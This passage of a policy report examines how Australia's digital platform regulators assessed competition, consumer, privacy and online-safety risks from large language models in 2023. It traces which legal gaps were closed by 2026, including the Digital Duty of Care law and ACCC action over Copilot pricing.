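The partnerships' effect on competition depends on what would have happened without them. Without Microsoft's money, OpenAI might have fallen behind, leaving Google with one fewer serious rival. But an investor that also sells computing and competing products has several ways to influence a young company, so an investment that increases competition between models can also reduce it in the markets around them.

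Open-weight models also weaken the argument. A start-up that can download a capable model doesn't have to spend $100 million training one, although it must still pay to run it. The OECD finds that open development has lowered entry costs and put pressure on incumbents' prices. But a firm that builds on someone else's model depends on that model's developer to keep releasing new ones, and fairly few developers are able to do so.

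Researchers tend to find both competition and concentration in the market. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find "fierce competition" among foundation models. CERRE concludes that several barriers turned out to be less significant than feared, but that a few large firms still play a major role across the industry. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic" despite its dynamism, and reports that the five largest US technology firms spent US$400 billion on capital investment in 2025.

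The ACCC's later work is less useful as a test, because the ACCC helped to write the working paper. In 2024 it said it would examine high barriers to entry and the risk that platforms would use LLMs to extend their market power, according to FST's *ACCC digital platforms report to investigate competition risks in AI*. These were largely the working paper's concerns. The ACCC's *Digital platform services inquiry final report* (2025) covers "potential and emerging" issues in generative AI and recommends that the ACCC keep monitoring new technologies. DP-REG confirms that the ACCC drew on the forum's working papers when it examined AI's effects on related markets, which partly explains any similarity between their conclusions.

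In the snapshot, the ACCC also warns that building AI into existing digital services may raise barriers to entry and make consumers less able or willing to switch. This advantage comes from distribution, so a platform could benefit even if its model were only the third or fourth best. DP-REG had made a similar point about Bing and Google's Bard chatbot, which required users to have Microsoft and Google accounts respectively.

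### Whether chatbots would unseat Google

DP-REG thought the potential for LLMs to end Google's dominance of search "may have been overstated", given that Google had about 94% of the Australian search market in 2021. Many commentators expected that outcome in early 2023, when Microsoft had put an LLM into Bing and downloads of the Bing app had risen tenfold. But Google already showed short answers above its results, and inaccurate replies might put people off chatbots. The large platforms were also quick to buy or copy new technology.

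The regulators' example is Neeva, a subscription search engine that former Google executives launched in 2021. Neeva had invested in AI-written answers with citations, but it announced in May 2023 that it would close the following month. DP-REG presents this as evidence that small firms struggle to compete with platforms that copy new technology and control access to data. Neeva's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, later gave a different explanation at Google's monopoly trial in the United States. According to the ACCC, he said Neeva couldn't attract enough regular users, largely because people stick with the default search engine in their browser.

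Defaults are powerful. The ACCC estimated that in August 2024 Google was the preset search engine on at least 91% of the browsers Australians used on phones, and 77% of those on desktop computers. Google paid US$26.3 billion in 2021 under its main agreements for default placement and pre-installation. Neeva's example therefore supports DP-REG's doubts about search, but it is weaker evidence about LLMs in general. There was no default chatbot when ChatGPT appeared, so OpenAI didn't have to persuade people to change a setting.

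By August 2024 Google's share of Australian search was still 94%, while Bing's had risen only from 3.9% to 4.7% in three years. The ACCC concluded that AI's effect on search had so far been limited, though it was too early to be certain about the future. DP-REG's prediction was therefore fairly clearly correct over its first year.

The share figure, however, is more than two years old, and it compares search engines only with one another, leaving out questions that people put to a chatbot instead. If Australians moved a third of their questions on every search engine to ChatGPT, Google could lose a good deal of business, yet its share would still be 94%. DP-REG reports that ChatGPT's website had 1.6 billion visits in March 2023, more than Bing's. So people were already using it in large numbers despite its errors, which weakens the regulators' suggestion that inaccuracy would hold chatbots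 back.

### Unfair conduct and collusion

DP-REG feared that large platforms would use LLMs to continue anti-competitive practices the ACCC had seen before. A platform might favour its own products in a chatbot's answers. This would be harder to notice than on a page of search results, because a user who gets a single recommendation can't see the alternatives. A platform might also tie a popular LLM to another service, such as its browser.

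The regulators' third concern was that a platform might withhold data from rivals. A chatbot needs fresh information to answer questions about recent events, and the ACCC reports that only Google and Microsoft maintain extensive English-language indexes of the web. The regulators had some evidence for this, since Microsoft had reportedly threatened to restrict Bing's search data for customers building competitors to GPT-4. They gave no case of a chatbot favouring its owner's products.

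The forum's working paper also describes two ways chatbots might help firms collude, and credits both to the OECD. In "generative collusion", a chatbot looks up rival chatbots' prices and terms and suggests changes to its own. In "platform collusion", firms in another industry give a chatbot their confidential prices and ask it about their competitors' prices.

The credit is misplaced, because both terms come from Technology's Legal Edge's *ChatGPT and competition law* (2023), a post on a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, which the regulators cite in the next endnote. The post raises the two ideas as initial questions, and DP-REG omits important parts of each. In its discussion of generative collusion, the post describes adjusting to a rival's public prices as normal and harmless. The worry is that most chatbots might do this and learn that cooperating is more profitable than competing. DP-REG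 includes only the harmless first step. The post also says that the ChatGPT of the time probably couldn't enable platform collusion. A chatbot doesn't normally pass one customer's messages to another, so someone would probably have to design a service for the purpose.

The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), the note that DP-REG cites, is mainly about pricing software. It identifies three routes to collusion: software that helps firms keep to an explicit agreement, competitors who all use the same supplier's pricing software, and programs that learn on their own to avoid competing. Sharing a supplier seemed the biggest threat. In a study of German petrol stations, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations once both had adopted pricing software. Prices didn't change where a station had no local competitor, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than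 just helping stations judge demand.

The evidence on self-taught collusion was less settled. In simulations, some programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, but other researchers found that this was slow and often failed. The OECD knew of no actual case. The ACCC nevertheless warned in 2025 that AI agents might collude in this way even if nobody intended them to. An agent that sets prices for a business needs no confidential information from a rival to do this. If every seller's agent matches a price cut immediately, no seller gains customers by cutting, and prices can stay high without any agreement.

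## What existing Australian law was said to cover

The working paper leaves the legal analysis to the regulators' joint submission of July 2023, which it attaches. The government had suggested that any response to AI should begin with the safeguards in existing law. In the submission, DP-REG agreed and gave an order of preference: apply existing law, strengthen it where it has gaps, and only then consider a separate regime for AI. The second step includes reforms already in progress for other reasons.

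This order still allows for an AI law, but it depends heavily on the second step, in which governments close the gaps in existing law. If they are slow, the public could wait years without either the repairs or a new law. The four regulators also have some interest in the outcome, since the preferred reforms would strengthen laws they already administer, though few people know the weaknesses of those laws better.

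### Obstacles to enforcing any law

The working paper lists practical problems that remain even where the law is clear. Much of the technical expertise is inside the firms the regulators oversee, so independent advice is hard to get. Firms may keep code and other technical material overseas, which makes it harder for Australian investigators to obtain. LLMs are too large to audit easily, and individual outputs are difficult to explain. The industry also changes so quickly that regulators struggle to decide which company should be responsible for what.

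Suppose a furniture shop in Perth licenses a chatbot from a start-up, which built it on an American company's model. The chatbot tells a customer she has 60 days to return a sofa, when the limit is 14. The shop is the obvious company to pursue, because a business can break the ban on misleading conduct without meaning to. But the shop can't retrain the model, and the developer that could do so never dealt with the customer.

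A model's opacity matters more under some laws than others. In the sofa case, the ACCC would need to show what the chatbot told the customer, but not why. The OAIC would need details of a model's training data to determine whether a developer had used someone's medical records. Material held overseas would be just as hard to obtain under a separate AI law, although such a law could require developers to keep better records.

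The regulators also worry about their own consultations, because an LLM can write thousands of submissions that all look different. Their source is an American commentary from January 2023 on whether this might happen, not a report that it has.

### What each law reached in 2023

The Australian Consumer Law bans misleading or deceptive conduct, unconscionable conduct and unfair contract terms. It applies to every product and service except financial ones, for which another regulator enforces similar rules. The bans apply whether a person or a program wrote the misleading words, and they also cover companies that exaggerate what their AI can do.

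The clearest gap concerned scams. An industry code required telephone companies to identify, trace and block scam calls and texts, but no law specifically required digital platforms to do the same. The code therefore didn't apply if a scammer sent a message through WhatsApp instead of SMS.

Consumer law also had no general ban on unfair trading, which includes conduct that harms customers without misleading them, such as making a subscription tedious to cancel. The ACCC wanted such a ban, a clearer statement of how the law applies to digital products, and an explicit duty on businesses to supply safe products.

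Competition law bans cartels and other cooperation between rivals that reduces competition. If two petrol station owners agree to add 10 cents a litre, they have formed a cartel. But if their pricing programs separately learn to keep prices high, nobody has agreed to anything, and DP-REG says this is likely to be legal. DP-REG proposes no reform to address such pricing, although it repeats the ACCC's call for codes to stop designated platforms from favouring or tying their own products.

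The ACMA had less power over misinformation. It oversaw a voluntary code for platforms, which the industry body DIGI managed. Broadcasters had firmer obligations to report facts accurately. The government was consulting on new powers. The ACMA had also recommended that DIGI and the code's signatories consider whether it dealt adequately with generative AI.

The Privacy Act applies to personal information whatever technology a business uses. DP-REG says this includes information that an algorithm creates about someone, so a false statement by a chatbot about a real person could fall within the Act. The regulators prefer broad principles to detailed rules about particular technologies, which can date quickly and leave gaps.

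However, the Act exempts businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less, with some exceptions. The submission mentions this threshold but does not call it a gap. OpenAI and Google are far above it, but a small business that puts customers' details into a chatbot might have no obligations under the Act.

eSafety had the most direct powers over what AI produces. Its complaint schemes covered child sexual exploitation and terrorist material, intimate images shared without consent, cyberbullying of children and serious abuse of adults. AI-made material counted if it met the same definitions. eSafety could also require companies to report on their safety measures, and it had issued 13 such notices since August 2022.

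The search engine code shows how existing law can adapt without a new Act of Parliament. Industry associations had drafted it before search companies announced generative AI features, so eSafety asked the associations to revise it. The version eSafety registered in September 2023 requires providers to prevent AI features from returning child sexual abuse material and to tell users when they are dealing with AI. It took effect in March 2024.

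eSafety admitted a larger weakness. Its Safety by Design programme, which encourages companies to reduce risks while they develop a product, was voluntary. Its enforceable powers generally applied only once a product was available to Australians, by which time developers had already made many of the important safety decisions.

### What followed

Progress since 2023 has been very uneven.

| Gap in 2023 | What followed |
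|---|---|
| No specific duty on platforms to identify and block scams | Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, but its arrangements for platforms were still incomplete in mid-2026 |
| No general ban on unfair trading | The government promised a ban in October 2024 and then consulted on its design |
| Unclear application of consumer law to digital products | In October 2025 a Treasury review found the law broadly suitable for AI, but in need of some clarification |
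| No special competition rules for large platforms | Treasury consulted on a new regime from December 2024 |
| Pricing programs that learn separately to raise prices | Draft cartel changes in September 2026 dealt with arrangements between employers, not with this problem |
| Voluntary misinformation code | The government abandoned its bill for stronger powers in November 2024 |
| Small businesses mostly exempt from the Privacy Act | Amendments in 2024 kept the exemption, and a second phase of reform was under way by September 2026 |
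| Online safety powers mostly limited to released products | Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Bill on 25 November 2026 |

Almost three years after the regulators identified the gap that the scams framework was meant to fill, the framework was law but not fully in operation. It is meant to make banks, telephone companies and digital platforms prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. DP-REG's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which the regulators signed in May and June 2026, still describes the ACCC as "anticipated" to be the regulator for platforms. DP-REG's current work plan likewise refers to a proposal that the Australian Financial Complaints Authority handle disputes.

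The misinformation bill, which would have let the ACMA enforce industry codes and make binding standards, failed for a different reason. Opponents saw it as a threat to free speech, and the government couldn't find enough votes in the Senate. The new duty of care may not fill the gap either. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) argued that the September draft's concept of safety was too narrow to cover risks to elections in practice.

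Privacy law changed more, though few of the changes are specific to LLMs. The 2024 amendments let people sue over serious invasions of privacy. From 10 December 2026, they also require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in certain automated decisions. This requirement responds to the concern raised in the submission that people can't understand what happens to their data, but it covers decisions about individuals, not training models on text from the web.

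### Three cases under existing law

In October 2025 the ACCC sued Microsoft over its Copilot AI assistant. Microsoft had added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 plans and raised the annual price of the personal plan from $109 to $159. The ACCC alleged that the company told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept the increase or cancel, without mentioning a "Classic" plan that excluded Copilot and kept the old price. Subscribers could find that plan only after starting to cancel.

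Microsoft apologised to the affected customers and offered refunds the following month. In July 2026, a British regulator opened an inquiry into similar conduct (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). The case is a good example of consumer law applying to an AI product without amendment. But the allegation is about how Microsoft presented its prices, so even a complete win for the ACCC would not settle who is responsible when Copilot misleads someone.

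eSafety's action against a British company that ran "nudify" services, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people, was closer to the technology itself. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned the company that it was breaking a mandatory industry standard by failing to prevent the creation of child sexual exploitation material. In November the company blocked Australians from using the services. The regulator got a result from an overseas company in about two months, though blocking one provider doesn't stop another from offering the same thing.

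The OAIC examined the training of a model after reports that I-MED, a large radiology company, had given patients' scans to an AI developer. It closed its inquiries in 2025, satisfied that I-MED had removed enough identifying detail that the scans no longer counted as personal information. The outcome shows that the Privacy Act can apply to training data and that a company can use such data lawfully. It offers less guidance on chatbots, because a developer that copies billions of web pages can't check each one the way a radiology company can prepare a defined set of scans.

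### The request for oversight before release

In the joint submission, the regulators ask the government to consider oversight "earlier in the process", so that guardrails are in place before the public can use a technology. This request is in slight tension with their order of preference. Parliament could meet the request by amending the Online Safety Act, which would be the second step in that order. It could also require developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a medicine, but that would be closer to the separate regime that DP-REG ranked last.

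The submission doesn't choose between these options. Amending the Online Safety Act fits the regulators' stated order better, but it would cover only one of their fields. A single model can help scammers, produce false accusations and reveal personal information, so separate checks by each regulator would probably repeat a lot of work. The case for one system would become stronger the more fully the government met the request.

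An independent review found that the Online Safety Act had not kept pace with rapid change, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (May 2026) proposed requiring services, including many chatbots and image generators, to prevent foreseeable serious harm. Providers would assess their risks at least once a year and whenever they made a significant change, such as adding a feature.

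The government introduced the bill in October 2026, and Parliament passed it in November. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that the law bars AI chatbots from building emotional intimacy with children. The maximum fine is A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, which would be A$5 billion for a company with revenue of A$100 billion.

The September draft gave individuals no right to sue. The government added one to win the Greens' votes, and *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes two legal academics who expect it to make platforms more accountable. It may also help with a problem the regulators raised in 2023, their own limited resources and expertise, because victims will no longer depend entirely on eSafety to bring a case. Victims will still have to prove what happened inside a company's systems, which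 can be just as hard for them as for the regulators.

The law goes only part of the way towards what DP-REG requested. A provider will have to look for risks in advance, but it won't need eSafety's approval to launch. *Digital Duty of Care*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Mallesons, explains that under the September draft, eSafety could demand to see a risk assessment within 30 days. This improves on a voluntary programme because a company that skipped the assessment would be breaking the law. But a careless assessment could still go unnoticed until someone was hurt.

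The bill also drew criticism from the other direction. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, objected to its "undefined concepts of harm", according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). Mallesons warned that heavy penalties could lead providers to remove lawful material as a precaution. Much will depend on the detailed rules and guidance, because the duty starts only 12 months after royal assent.

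The duty of care will eventually replace the existing codes, along with the 2023 search code. Until then the codes remain in force, including newer ones that require age checks for some material. Digital Watch's *Australia introduces strict online child safety rules covering AI chatbots* describes what they cover. In March 2026, eSafety warned that a company that ignores a direction to comply with a code faces a penalty of up to $49.5 million.

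### Existing law or a separate AI regime

For a time, the government seemed likely to go further than DP-REG had suggested. It concluded in January 2024 that existing laws didn't do enough to prevent harm from AI. That September it proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, risk management and human oversight, for AI in high-risk settings and for the most general models. It offered three ways to impose them: amending existing laws one at a time, passing a framework law with common definitions, or passing a standalone AI Act.

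The first of these options is closest to DP-REG's 2023 position. A month earlier, in DP-REG's *Examination of technology* paper on multimodal models, the regulators had concluded that some aspects of their existing frameworks could address the harms. According to DP-REG's annual review, the four regulators lodged a joint submission on the guardrails in October 2024 and commented on the options.

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the proposed standalone guardrails, chose to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators, and set up an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise on gaps. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended that August that ministers pause the guardrails until they finished reviewing existing law. The Commission wanted AI-specific rules only as a last resort, after existing law, which is very close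 to the order DP-REG had proposed two years before.

Defenders of this approach reasonably argue that a customer who loses money to a misleading promise is equally worse off whether a salesperson or a chatbot made it, so it would be odd to have different rules for each. A new law would also need a definition of AI that stayed useful as the technology changed, and businesses would bear the cost of working out how it fitted with laws they already follow.

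Critics reply that relying on existing law leaves too much to chance. Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed the AI guardrails, called for a single AI Act after leaving the ministry in 2025. One argument for such an Act is that some risks don't clearly fall to any existing regulator. DP-REG notes that LLMs could help unskilled people write malicious software. Criminal law can punish the person who uses that software, but none of DP-REG's four regulators has a general power to make developers test whether a model can help write it before they release the model.

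The record since 2023 partly supports both sides. Reform of existing law produced the duty of care, a large change that covers AI without being an AI law, but it took more than three years and left the problem of pricing algorithms unsolved. The critics are probably right that reforming one statute at a time is slow, but a separate regime wouldn't necessarily have been quicker. An AI Act with powers over false content similar to those in the misinformation bill would have met the same objections in the same Senate.

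DP-REG remains a forum for cooperation, and its 2026 memorandum creates no binding obligations. A member can refuse a request for information for any reason unless another law requires it to share, and can leave with 14 days' notice. This limits what the forum can do about a chatbot that raises problems in several fields, since each regulator still has to act under its own law.

The forum's priorities for 2024–26 included responding to the benefits, risks and harms of technology, "including AI models". Its priorities for 2026–28 no longer list AI models separately. They refer more broadly to rapidly developing technologies and add "right-size regulation", which means supporting innovation while protecting Australians. The regulators may now regard AI as part of their ordinary work. They have set four measures of progress: signing the memorandum, holding an event with civil society groups,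 running staff training sessions and publishing a paper on dispute resolution.
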